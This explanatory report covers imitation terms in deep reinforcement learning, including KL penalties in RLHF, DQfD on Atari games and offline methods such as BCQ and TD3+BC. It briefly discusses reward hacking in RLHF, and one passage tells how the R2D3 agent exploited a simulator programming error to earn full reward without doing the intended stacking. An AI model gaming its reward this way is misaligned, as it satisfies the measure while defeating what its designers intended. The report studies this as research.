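# Imitation terms in deep reinforcement learning and what they teach about RLHF

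## What is an imitation term, and why add one to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. An imitation term is a part of the training objective that rewards the agent for matching the behavior in human demonstrations or logged data, or the behavior of a second policy trained on them. Researchers have used imitation terms to train game players and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chat assistants to human judgments of their answers, includes a similar term. An agent trained with an imitation term learns from both the reward and the recorded behavior, and most of the difficulties lie in deciding how to weigh the two when they disagree.

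### Policies, values and cloned behavior

In one reinforcement learning task, a simulated robot hand has to open a door. At each step the simulator supplies a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) uses a door task whose state has 39 numbers. The agent chooses an *action*, here a movement of the hand, and the simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, for example 1 if the door is open and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an attempt, often with later rewards discounted, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

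Two further quantities measure how good an action is. The *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* is this Q-value minus the policy's average return from the same state. Suppose the hand is on the handle, and from there the current policy opens the door in 40 percent of attempts. If it opens the door in 70 percent of the attempts that start by turning the handle, then (without discounting) the Q-value of turning is 0.7 and its advantage is 0.3. A policy improves by shifting probability toward actions with positive advantage.

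All this carries over to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is often simpler to treat the whole response as one action.

*Behavior cloning* (BC) trains a network to imitate demonstrations, without using reward. A person steers the hand through several door openings, the computer records the action taken in each state, and the network learns by supervised training to give those actions high probability. Rudner and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are expensive and therefore few, so cloning alone seldom yields a good policy in a complex environment. The agent usually has to build on the cloned behavior through practice.

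How much practice the agent gets depends on the setting. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) distinguishes settings by where the experience comes from. In on-policy learning, the agent gathers new experience with its current policy after every update. An off-policy method may also learn from experience that earlier policies collected, so it needs much less interaction. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment during training. Whatever produced the dataset is called the *behavior policy*. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines it as how often each action appears in the data for each state, so it exists even when several people or programs contributed. If one operator always turns a handle with the fingers and another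 always presses it with the palm, the behavior policy is a mixture of the two that neither operator followed. Developers rarely know the behavior policy directly, so they use a cloned policy in its place.

### The general objective

Most methods that combine reward with imitation fit one pattern:

maximize  E[reward] − c · D(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the *reference policy* it should stay close to, D measures the distance between them, and c is the *imitation coefficient*, which sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure from π_ref. When D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the coefficient is usually written β. Some methods instead measure the distance to recorded actions, so they need no separate reference network.

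Offline methods use a learned Q-function in place of the reward in the objective. For instance, *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the objective as the expected Q-value minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the policy that generated the data.

Where the penalty is applied also matters. Wu and colleagues distinguish a *value penalty*, which enters the Q-function along with the reward, from *policy regularization*, which applies only when the policy is updated. With a value penalty, the Q-function also counts future departures from the reference, so an action loses value if it leads to states where only unusual behavior earns reward. Policy regularization counts the departure in each state separately. The common form of RLHF uses a value penalty, since the KL divergence can be included in the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better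 viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) rewrites the objective as ordinary reward maximization in which each response earns r + β(log π_ref − log π).

The KL penalty is an imitation term when its reference policy comes from demonstrations or data. It then discourages the agent from trying other actions wherever the reference gives most of its probability to a few. Rudner and colleagues note that a uniform reference policy, which gives every action the same probability, turns the penalty, up to a constant, into the entropy bonus of Soft Actor–Critic, a standard algorithm for robot control. That bonus encourages the agent to try different actions.

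### Three reasons for the term

A hand that starts with random movements may never open the door. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the hand receives only zeros until it succeeds, and these don't show which attempt came closest. A term that pulls the policy toward demonstrations brings the hand to the handle from the start, so some attempts succeed and ordinary reinforcement learning has rewards to learn from. Rudner and colleagues write that methods of this kind need much less interaction with the environment and reliably solve tasks that standard deep reinforcement learning had not solved. Imitation here helps the policy find reward, and the result is still judged by reward alone.

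A second reason to add an imitation term is that value estimates can be wrong. An agent that can practise corrects its estimates: if it tries a promising action and the door stays shut, it lowers that action's estimated value. An offline agent cannot make this correction. Its Q-function must extrapolate to movements that are not in the data, which produces what is called extrapolation error, and a policy that maximizes the Q-function will favor the movements whose values are overestimated. Wu and colleagues give this as the intuition behind the offline methods that hold the policy near the behavior policy. The imitation term keeps the policy close to actions whose estimates are based on data, even if the people or programs that produced the data were mediocre.

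The third reason would apply even with perfect exploration and perfect estimates. Sometimes developers want behavior that resembles human behavior, in its manner or its variety, and the reward does not measure this. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one response has the highest reward, a language model that maximizes expected reward will produce that response every time. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a separate problem from poor exploration or a faulty reward, because nobody would want a model that can write only one response, even if that response were the best. They report that in earlier experiments on translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, reward maximization made text less fluent and more repetitive. A wish for variety could also be treated as one more preference that a complete reward would include. Korbak and colleagues would largely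 agree, since they present the KL penalty as a way of writing that preference into the reward.

The reason for adding an imitation term determines how long the term is needed. If demonstrations serve to guide exploration, the term could in principle be removed once the hand can open the door. If the term protects against misjudged actions, it is needed for as long as the agent has too little data to judge them well. If the developers prefer human-like behavior, the term is needed indefinitely, and they don't consider the reward the agent gives up for that behavior a loss.

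### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF has three stages (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Developers first train a pretrained language model to imitate written example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ is the logistic function. A response that scores 2 points higher is therefore preferred about 88 percent of the time. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the language model to maximize the score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is normally the SFT model.

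According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this KL penalty is the most popular form of regularization in RLHF and is used to prevent over-optimization of the reward model. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two purposes, preventing reward hacking (high scores for responses that people would not prefer) and maintaining linguistic competence. These correspond to the second and third reasons above, but in RLHF the reward itself can also be wrong. The simulator's reward depends on whether the door is actually open, so only the agent's forecasts can be mistaken. The RLHF reward is estimated from a finite set of comparisons, and further training against the same reward model cannot correct its errors.

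### Two directions of the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two policies is an average of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the policies are identical. It is also lopsided, since the result depends on which policy supplies the average. In a given state:

reverse KL:  KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

forward KL:  KL(π_ref, π) = Σ π_ref(a) · log[π_ref(a) / π(a)]

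The sums run over actions a. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's actions, while forward KL averages over the reference's actions. RLHF penalizes reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues observe that behavior cloning minimizes forward KL, with the data in place of the reference.

Suppose that human operators with a hand on the door handle turn it with the fingers 70 percent of the time, press it with the palm 29 percent of the time, hook it with the wrist 1 percent of the time, and never strike the door. A policy that always uses the palm has a moderate reverse KL of log(1/0.29), about 1.24, but its forward KL is infinite because it never does two things that the operators do. A policy that copies the operators nine times out of ten and strikes the door the tenth time has a forward KL of only about 0.11, but its reverse KL is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) states the general rule for language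 models that reverse KL penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference but does not penalize the loss of valid ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls forward KL "mode-covering", since it penalizes too little probability on anything the reference supports. The two penalties can therefore favor quite different compromises when, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) specifies, the policy network cannot match the reference exactly.

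### The best policy under a reverse-KL penalty

For the reverse KL one can write down the best policy exactly. Fix a state, let r(a) be the reward of action a, and consider the objective

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Now define a candidate by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π_opt(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β · log[π_opt(a)/π_ref(a)] + β · log Z. Put this into J, and the terms in log π_ref cancel:

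J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt)

The first part does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise. So π_opt is the unique best policy, and the best attainable value is β · log Z. Zhao reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the derivation given here, which needs only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. The last equation also implies that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_opt.

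The result predates RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the exponential form to Todorov and Kappen's work in control theory in the 2000s and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In tasks with many steps, a Q-function replaces the reward but the formula is otherwise the same, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows for token-by-token text generation. The Q-function must include future penalties. Subtracting the corresponding state value from it gives an advantage and eliminates Z, leaving π_ref · exp(A/β), as derived in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

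To see the formula at work, let the door task pay for speed, so that the four movements earn 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Movement | Reward | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with the fingers | 1 | 70% | 67.8% | 44.8% | under 0.001% |
| Press with the palm | 2 | 29% | 31.0% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| Hook with the wrist | 3 | 1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 99.9% |
| Strike the door | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

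At β = 1, the expected reward rises from 1.31 under the reference to 1.60, and the KL penalty offsets 0.15 of that gain. As β approaches infinity, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every action, so the policy approaches the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward action among those with nonzero probability under the reference. If several actions tie, the policy divides the probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

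This second limit describes the ideal optimum, which a real network may not be able to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. The ideal policy would then keep all the valid outputs in their original proportions. When the network cannot represent that policy, the paper predicts that a small β drives training toward a few valid outputs, losing the variety that the penalty should have protected. The prediction is qualitative, but it is a reason not to treat the formula as a description of what training produces.

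Striking the door has the highest reward, but its probability is zero in every column because any positive β puts an infinite penalty on an action that the reference never takes. If β is exactly zero, the penalty disappears and striking becomes the best policy. In theory, then, even a very weak KL penalty differs from no penalty.

Hard zeros are rare in practice because a neural policy usually gives every action some probability. By the formula, an action that is k times less likely than another under the reference needs β · log k more reward to become equally likely under the optimal policy. For a factor of a thousand, that is about 6.9β. In robotics, problems arise when the reference policy is overconfident. Rudner and colleagues show that for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies common in robot control, the KL divergence grows without bound as the reference's variance shrinks to zero. For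 language models, the problem is length, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each half as likely under the reference as its counterpart in a rival response, needs about 69β more reward to become equally probable. *SAGE* (2026) applies this to training on problems with checkable answers. Since the optimum multiplies the reference, lines of reasoning that the reference model rarely produces stay suppressed, and exploration remains largely within what that model already does.

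## How does DQfD use demonstrations to speed up learning?

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) trains a single Q-function, and its imitation term acts directly on the Q-values. It has no KL penalty or reference policy. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). They designed it for systems such as data centers, where engineers have records of an earlier controller but no accurate simulator, so a learner has to perform acceptably from its first action. They tested it on Atari video games, and other researchers later used it to build an agent that learned Atari games from human preferences.

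DQfD extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play from the screen image. The network takes in the last four frames and outputs one Q-value for each joystick action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. It stores each *transition* (state, action, reward and next state) in a memory, the replay buffer. Training draws small batches from this buffer and moves each Q-value toward a target:

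target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.99 in the Atari tests. The difference between the target and the current Q-value is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The Q-function satisfies the *Bellman equation* when the Q-values of consecutive states are consistent with each other and with the rewards between them.

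### Pre-training and the four losses

DQfD starts without playing. For 750,000 updates the network trains only on batches of human transitions, with a loss that has four parts:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ · J_n(Q) + λ₂ · J_E(Q) + λ₃ · J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the squared one-step TD error. To reduce overestimation, the current network selects the best next action and an older copy of the network estimates its value. J_n is the squared error against a target that sums ten rewards and a Q-value for the state that follows, so a single update can carry a reward back ten steps. J_L2 penalizes large network weights, a common way to keep a network from memorizing a small dataset. Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

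J_E is the imitation term, a *large-margin loss*:

J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the human took in state s. The margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other one. The loss is zero only if the Q-value of the human's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

Suppose the human jumped in some state, and the network values jumping at 2.0, moving left at 2.5 and moving right at 1.0.

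| Action | Q-value at first | With margin | Q-value after training | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (the human's choice) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Move left | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.85 | 2.65 |
| Move right | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

At first, the largest value after adding the margin is 3.3, for moving left, so J_E is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Minimizing J_E raises the value of jumping and lowers the value of moving left at the same rate, without changing the value of moving right. If the values could move independently and no other loss affected them, training would stop when jumping reached 2.65 and moving left reached 1.85, because jumping would then lead by 0.8 and J_E would be zero. A cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for behavior cloning, never reaches zero, so it would keep widening the lead.

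### Why the agent needs both kinds of loss

If the human never moved left in this state, the value of 2.5 for that move is pure extrapolation. Without J_E, Q-learning would still use it, because it takes the maximum over all actions. With no reward on the way, the target for the preceding state would be 0.99 · 2.5, about 2.48, instead of the 0.99 · 2.0 = 1.98 that the recorded action would give. The error would then spread to the state before that one, and so on back through the game. Pre-training is offline, so the agent cannot correct the error by playing, and Hester and colleagues conclude that pre-training has no effect without the supervised loss. J_E makes the human's action the highest-valued one, so the maximum falls on an action whose outcome is in the data.

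Training with J_E alone fails for a different reason. J_E compares actions only within one state, so adding 100 to all three values leaves it unchanged. A network trained with J_E alone could imitate the human perfectly and still assign values near 2 on one screen and near 102 on the next, with no reward in between. When Q-learning began, its first updates would make large corrections to these arbitrary values, which could easily erase the preferences the network had copied. The TD losses make the values consistent during pre-training, so the agent can keep improving the same Q-function when it starts to play.

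### Mixed replay after pre-training

When play begins, the agent adds its own transitions to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the human's. Each batch is drawn from both sources by *prioritized replay*, which draws a transition more often if the network predicts it badly. A transition's priority is the size of its last TD error plus a constant, 1.0 for human transitions and 0.001 for the agent's, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to the priority raised to the power 0.4. A human transition is therefore drawn about 16 times as often as one of the agent's if both have a TD error of zero, but only 1.3 times as often if both have an error of 1. DQfD also shrinks the updates from transitions that are drawn often, so the larger constant adds less weight to the demonstrations than these ratios alone would.

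DQfD applies the TD losses to both the demonstrations and the agent's own transitions, but applies J_E only to the demonstrations. The coefficient of J_E stays at 1 throughout, but the term has less influence as the agent's own transitions fill more of each batch. With 5,574 human transitions and uniform sampling, demonstrations make up half of a batch once the agent has stored 5,574 transitions of its own, and about 5 percent once it has stored 100,000.

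To see why the share matters, suppose that play shows moving left to be worth 2.5 after all, and jumping 2.0. Let training fit each value with a squared error of weight 1 and add J_E with weight w. The minimum lies at

Q(left) = 2.5 − w/2  and  Q(jump) = 2.0 + w/2

At w = 1 jumping gets 2.5 and moving left 2.0, so the agent keeps the human's inferior move. It switches to the better one only when w falls below 0.5. Fewer demonstrations in the batches therefore have much the same effect as a smaller coefficient. (Another remedy is to apply the imitation loss only where the Q-function already prefers the demonstrated action.)

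In DQfD, the share of human transitions in the training samples never reaches zero, and it doesn't fall equally in every game. Hester and colleagues measured how often training drew these transitions relative to uniform sampling. The ratio settled at a roughly constant level in most games but kept rising in Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. They attribute the rise to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful. Because TD errors drive the sampling, the rise is direct evidence only that the network predicted those transitions poorly.

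### Results on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues picked 42 games at random and had one person play each of them between three and twelve times. The recordings range from 5,574 transitions in Road Runner to 75,472 in Q-Bert, about a thousandth of what the agent gathers by playing. The researchers compared DQfD with a strong version of DQN that used prioritized replay and ten-step returns but no demonstrations, and with a network that only imitated the human. All three learned from the logarithm of the game's rewards. Earlier agents had capped every reward at 1, so in Private Eye they had no reason to prefer 25,000 points to 10, even though a human player does.

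Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the baseline in 41 games, and the baseline needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, in runs of 200 million. DQfD also started above the imitation-only network in 31 games. Its mean score was higher than the imitation-only network's in 39 games and higher than the best human demonstration in 14. The imitation-only network scored below the human in every game.

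This last figure measures a head start, and it leaves open which method finishes ahead. In Road Runner, for instance, the baseline drew level after 36 million steps and the two then scored about the same. Hester and colleagues also list each method's best stretch of 3 million steps, averaged over four runs. By that measure the baseline is ahead in 22 of the 42 games, although in eight of them by less than 5 percent. Some of the larger differences, in both directions, are these:

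| Game | Human demonstrations | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Gravitar | 2,950 to 13,400 | 1,685 | 2,796 | 248 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,655 |

Demonstrations help most where an agent exploring on its own finds almost no reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, though even there DQfD scores far below the human. In Video Pinball, the baseline ends with five times DQfD's score. The comparison can't show whether J_E causes such losses, because the baseline also lacks the pre-training, the permanently stored demonstrations and the penalty on network weights. Weak demonstrations don't fully explain the losses either, since the human played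 both Breakout and Pong badly, yet DQfD finished ahead of the baseline in Breakout and behind it in Pong.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, removing the supervised margin loss J_E and the ten-step loss one at a time. Without J_E, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early scores nearly as much. They also compared DQfD with three earlier ways of giving demonstrations to DQN. One fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start and lets the agent overwrite them, another keeps demonstrations in every batch without a supervised loss, and the third is close to DQfD but uses cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. DQfD beat all three, and the cross-entropy version did much better than the two methods without a supervised loss. Some supervised loss was evidently essential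 on these games, and its exact form mattered less. However, these are only two of 42 games, and both are among the 11 in which DQfD set a record.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) reports a different result for a larger agent, Ape-X DQfD, trained on the same 42 games with 128 copies playing in parallel. The training skipped pre-training, drew 25 percent of every batch from demonstrations, and applied J_E only to the best human episode of each game. The agent scored 29,384 in Montezuma's Revenge and matched or beat an average human in 39 games, compared with 25 for DQfD. In the six games used to test the parts separately, removing J_E made no significant difference. Removing the demonstrations greatly hurt performance in the games with rare rewards, but in Seaquest, which random exploration covers well, the agent did as well or better without them.

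Pohlen and colleagues think J_E mattered little because it covered a single episode. The lack of pre-training may be another reason. An agent that plays from the first update can test an overrated action almost at once, so it has less need for a loss that keeps such values low. The demonstrations then serve mainly as experience, giving Q-learning rewarded transitions to learn from before the agent has found any reward itself.

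### Changing the share of demonstrations

The share of demonstrations in each batch therefore also controls the strength of imitation, alongside the coefficient of J_E. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to set this share. If old and new data are stored in one buffer, the share depends on the size of the dataset and falls as training adds new data. With separate buffers, the developer chooses the share, and the methods RLPD and Cal-QL both keep it at 50 percent.

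Much smaller shares of demonstration data can work better. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, such as knocking a ball off a stand with a bat and using the ball to open a door. The agent earns a reward only after a long sequence of correct steps, and the layout changes with every attempt, so it cannot succeed by repeating recorded actions. Their agent, R2D3, trains on 100 demonstrations per task with ordinary Q-learning losses and no margin loss. It learned six of the eight tasks, while the same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any of them.

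Gulcehre and colleagues then trained 120 agents on those six tasks with four different shares of demonstrations. Lower shares did consistently better overall. The best share was 1 in 256 on four tasks, or one recorded sequence in every eight batches on average, and all the shares did about equally well on the other two. They suspect that larger shares make the agent overfit the demonstrations. Even the small share changed how the agent explored. In a block-pushing task, R2D3 stayed near the relevant objects and moved them more often than the agent without demonstrations, long before it could solve the task regularly.

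With so small a share of demonstrations, R2D3 could depart from the humans' methods. In one task, the humans stacked two blocks to keep a sensor pressed. R2D3 instead learned to press one block against the sensor in a particular way, which kept it active because of a programming error and earned the full reward. Even an exact reward in a simulator can differ from what its designers intended. After Gulcehre and colleagues corrected the error, the agent learned to stack.

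Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, go further and remove the demonstrations during training. Their method, ForgER, keeps DQfD's losses and its pre-training, after which the agent's own share of each batch grows linearly:

agent's share in episode k = min(1, k/d)

From episode d onward the batches contain no demonstrations, and since J_E applies only to those, the imitation term disappears as well.

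Skrynnik and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, with demonstrations of three quality levels from one trained agent. They removed the demonstrations immediately after pre-training, phased them out by episode 500 or 2,500, or kept them at half of every batch. When good demonstrations were phased out gradually, the score dipped briefly as their share of each batch became small, then rose well above the demonstrator's. The large gain came only once the demonstrations were gone, so the slower schedule delayed it. Dropping good demonstrations right after pre-training failed because the agent still needed them to guide its early play. Here the imitation term helped at first but later hindered learning, and the right time to remove it depended on the task. Skrynnik and colleagues treat d as a setting to tune each time.

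ForgER also outperformed DQfD in Minecraft, collecting 62 pieces of wood to DQfD's 49 on a task with a limit of 64. The ForgER paper attributes the difference to overfitting caused by the margin loss, and supports this with maps of which parts of the image influenced each network. DQfD's network responded to blocks unrelated to trees. But the benefit of forgetting depended on how well the human's actions translated into the agent's. Forgetting beat a fixed share of 10 percent with a crude set of 7 actions, but the difference was insignificant with a better set of 10.

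*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) also reduces the share of older data over time. It starts with equal parts of simulated and real experience and lowers the simulated part to zero, because the simulator's physics are slightly wrong. *Jacta* (2024), however, finds little difference on a manipulation task between a constant share of demonstrations, a share that falls as the agent succeeds more often, and demonstrations only at the start. The demonstrations in that task came from a planning program and were too poor to imitate directly.

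In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) let the agent choose which demonstrations it gets. The agent asks the expert for an action only when its uncertainty about the current state is high compared with recent states. On four tasks, it learned faster than methods that received the same number of demonstrations without asking.

*ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single share is best for every dataset and every stage of training. Its program tries several shares while the agent learns and favors those that score well. The score measures how much higher the Q-function rates the agent's actions than the recorded ones in states from the old dataset. It then subtracts a multiple of the same gap in states from recent play, where the paper takes a large gap as a sign of overestimated values. Yang and colleagues report better results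 than fixed shares and earlier selection rules. But the method assumes that the old data cover their own region densely enough for the Q-function to rank actions correctly there.

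## Why must a policy trained on fixed data stay near that data?

During pre-training, DQfD learns only from recorded transitions. The agent then starts to play, and the results show whether its actions are as good as the Q-function predicted. An offline agent never gets this check, so errors in its Q-function can compound. This is the main reason offline methods keep the policy close to the data.

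### How one overestimate grows

A simulated robot moves by setting the torque at each joint, and no network can output a separate Q-value for each of infinitely many torques, as DQN does for joystick actions. *Actor-critic* methods use two networks instead. The *critic* takes a state and an action and estimates their Q-value. The *actor* is the policy π, which here outputs a single action π(s) for each state. Training moves the critic toward the target

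r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

and adjusts the actor to raise Q(s, π(s)). On a fixed dataset, the state s, the recorded action, the reward r and the next state s′ all come from the data. The action π(s′) comes from the actor, and the dataset may contain nothing like it.

Suppose the critic overestimates the value of an unseen action in s′. The actor learns to choose that action, and the inflated estimate enters the target for the previous step, so the critic raises its value for a recorded action too. Because a network generalizes between similar inputs, this update can also raise the original overestimate, and the next round begins from a higher value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error.

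Extrapolation errors may initially be too high or too low, but the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it selects the overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this bias may even be useful when an agent can interact with its environment, because it leads the agent to try the actions whose values are most uncertain, and the results correct the estimates.

Offline, even a small error can grow large. Take a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and suppose the recorded action keeps it upright in much the same state. With γ = 0.99, the true value of that action is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now let the critic always rate some unrecorded action higher than the recorded one by a fraction e. The actor chooses it, and the critic's value for the recorded action moves toward the solution of

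Q = 1 + 0.99 · (1 + e) · Q

If e is half a percent, the solution is 198, nearly twice the true value. If e is above about 1 percent, there is no positive solution and the estimate grows without limit. Real networks don't err by a constant fraction, but the example shows that even a small error can greatly inflate the estimate when each target contains the previous estimate.

### Two agents, one dataset

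Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They trained agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, on three kinds of fixed or borrowed data.

One dataset held a million transitions from a trained expert. The offline agent soon learned to take actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Good demonstrations did not help because an expert repeats itself, so the agent must extrapolate to estimate the value of almost any other action. Another dataset contained everything an agent had done in a million steps of training with heavy random noise added to its actions. This dataset had much wider coverage, but the value estimates were still unstable and performance suffered.

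In the most informative experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time from the same growing buffer, but only one controlled the robot. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Both used the same algorithm and transitions, so poor data cannot explain the gap. When the active agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the outcome went into the buffer. The passive agent overrated different actions because its network had started from different random weights, and neither agent tried them.

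A follow-up comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), confirmed that standard methods do poorly on data from a single behavior policy, and found that the offline methods of the time also failed to outperform that policy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on 26 tasks. It found that methods without a constraint often failed even on data from many different agents, which might be expected to cover enough actions to make a constraint unnecessary.

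### What staying near the data guarantees

Fujimoto and colleagues proved how closely a policy must stay to the data in a simple case, where there are finitely many states and actions and each action in a given state always has the same outcome. In this case, the dataset gives a policy's exact value, whatever the reward function, if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions in the states it visits. If the data also contain an action for every recorded next state that doesn't end the episode, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions converges to the best policy that the data allow. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, and it can do better by joining good parts of different recordings.

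When outcomes are random, one recorded transition is no longer enough. With continuous torques, no action ever recurs exactly, so a practical method has to use actions that resemble recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model of the data. The agent samples n actions from this model for the current state, another network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this amounts to behavior cloning, and as both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Like an imitation coefficient, n and Φ control how closely the policy follows the data.

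BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in every test. Behavior cloning did best on the expert data. But when the demonstrator acted at random 30 percent of the time and its other actions had noise added, BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator, while cloning did poorly.

### The TD3+BC objective

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this machinery an offline method needs. They started from TD3, an improved relative of DDPG that trains two critics and puts the lower of their estimates in the target. Its actor maximizes the average of Q(s, π(s)). TD3+BC adds one term:

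maximize  E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

where a is the recorded action in state s and the average runs over the dataset. The only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing the objective by λ gives the general form from the start of this report, with an imitation coefficient of 1/λ, so a larger λ means weaker imitation.

The term changes the actor's loss but not the critic's, so it is policy regularization in Wu and colleagues' sense. It still interrupts the feedback loop because the next-state actions in the critic's targets come from a slowly updated copy of the actor, as *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the actor stays near recorded actions, the actions used in the targets do too.

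Fujimoto and Gu chose squared distance for its simplicity and saw no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of closeness to another. But for a given state, the average squared distance equals the squared distance to the mean recorded action plus a constant, so the term pulls the actor toward that mean. If half of the recorded torques are −0.8 and half are +0.8, the mean is 0, a torque that nobody applied and at which the critic also has to extrapolate.

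### Why TD3+BC divides by the size of the Q-values

If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance for one joint can never exceed 4. Q-values have no such limit, since they grow in proportion to the rewards. A fixed λ would therefore mean something different in every task. Fujimoto and Gu set

λ = α / (mean of |Q(s, a)|)

with α = 2.5. They compute the mean over each training batch and treat it as a constant when they update the actor.

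Suppose a robot has one joint, the recorded torque is 0, and the critic gives torque x the value 100 + 20x. If the mean absolute Q-value in the batch is 100, λ is 0.025. The actor maximizes 0.025 · (100 + 20x) − x², which gives x = 0.25, a quarter of the way from the recorded torque to the limit. Changing the units so that every reward is ten times as large leaves the task the same but also makes all Q-values ten times as large.

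| Rewards | Q-value of torque x | Torque chosen with λ fixed at 0.025 | Torque chosen with λ = 2.5 / mean of \|Q\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 + 20x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Multiplied by ten | 1,000 + 200x | 1 (the limit) | 0.25 |
| Divided by ten | 10 + 2x | 0.025 | 0.25 |

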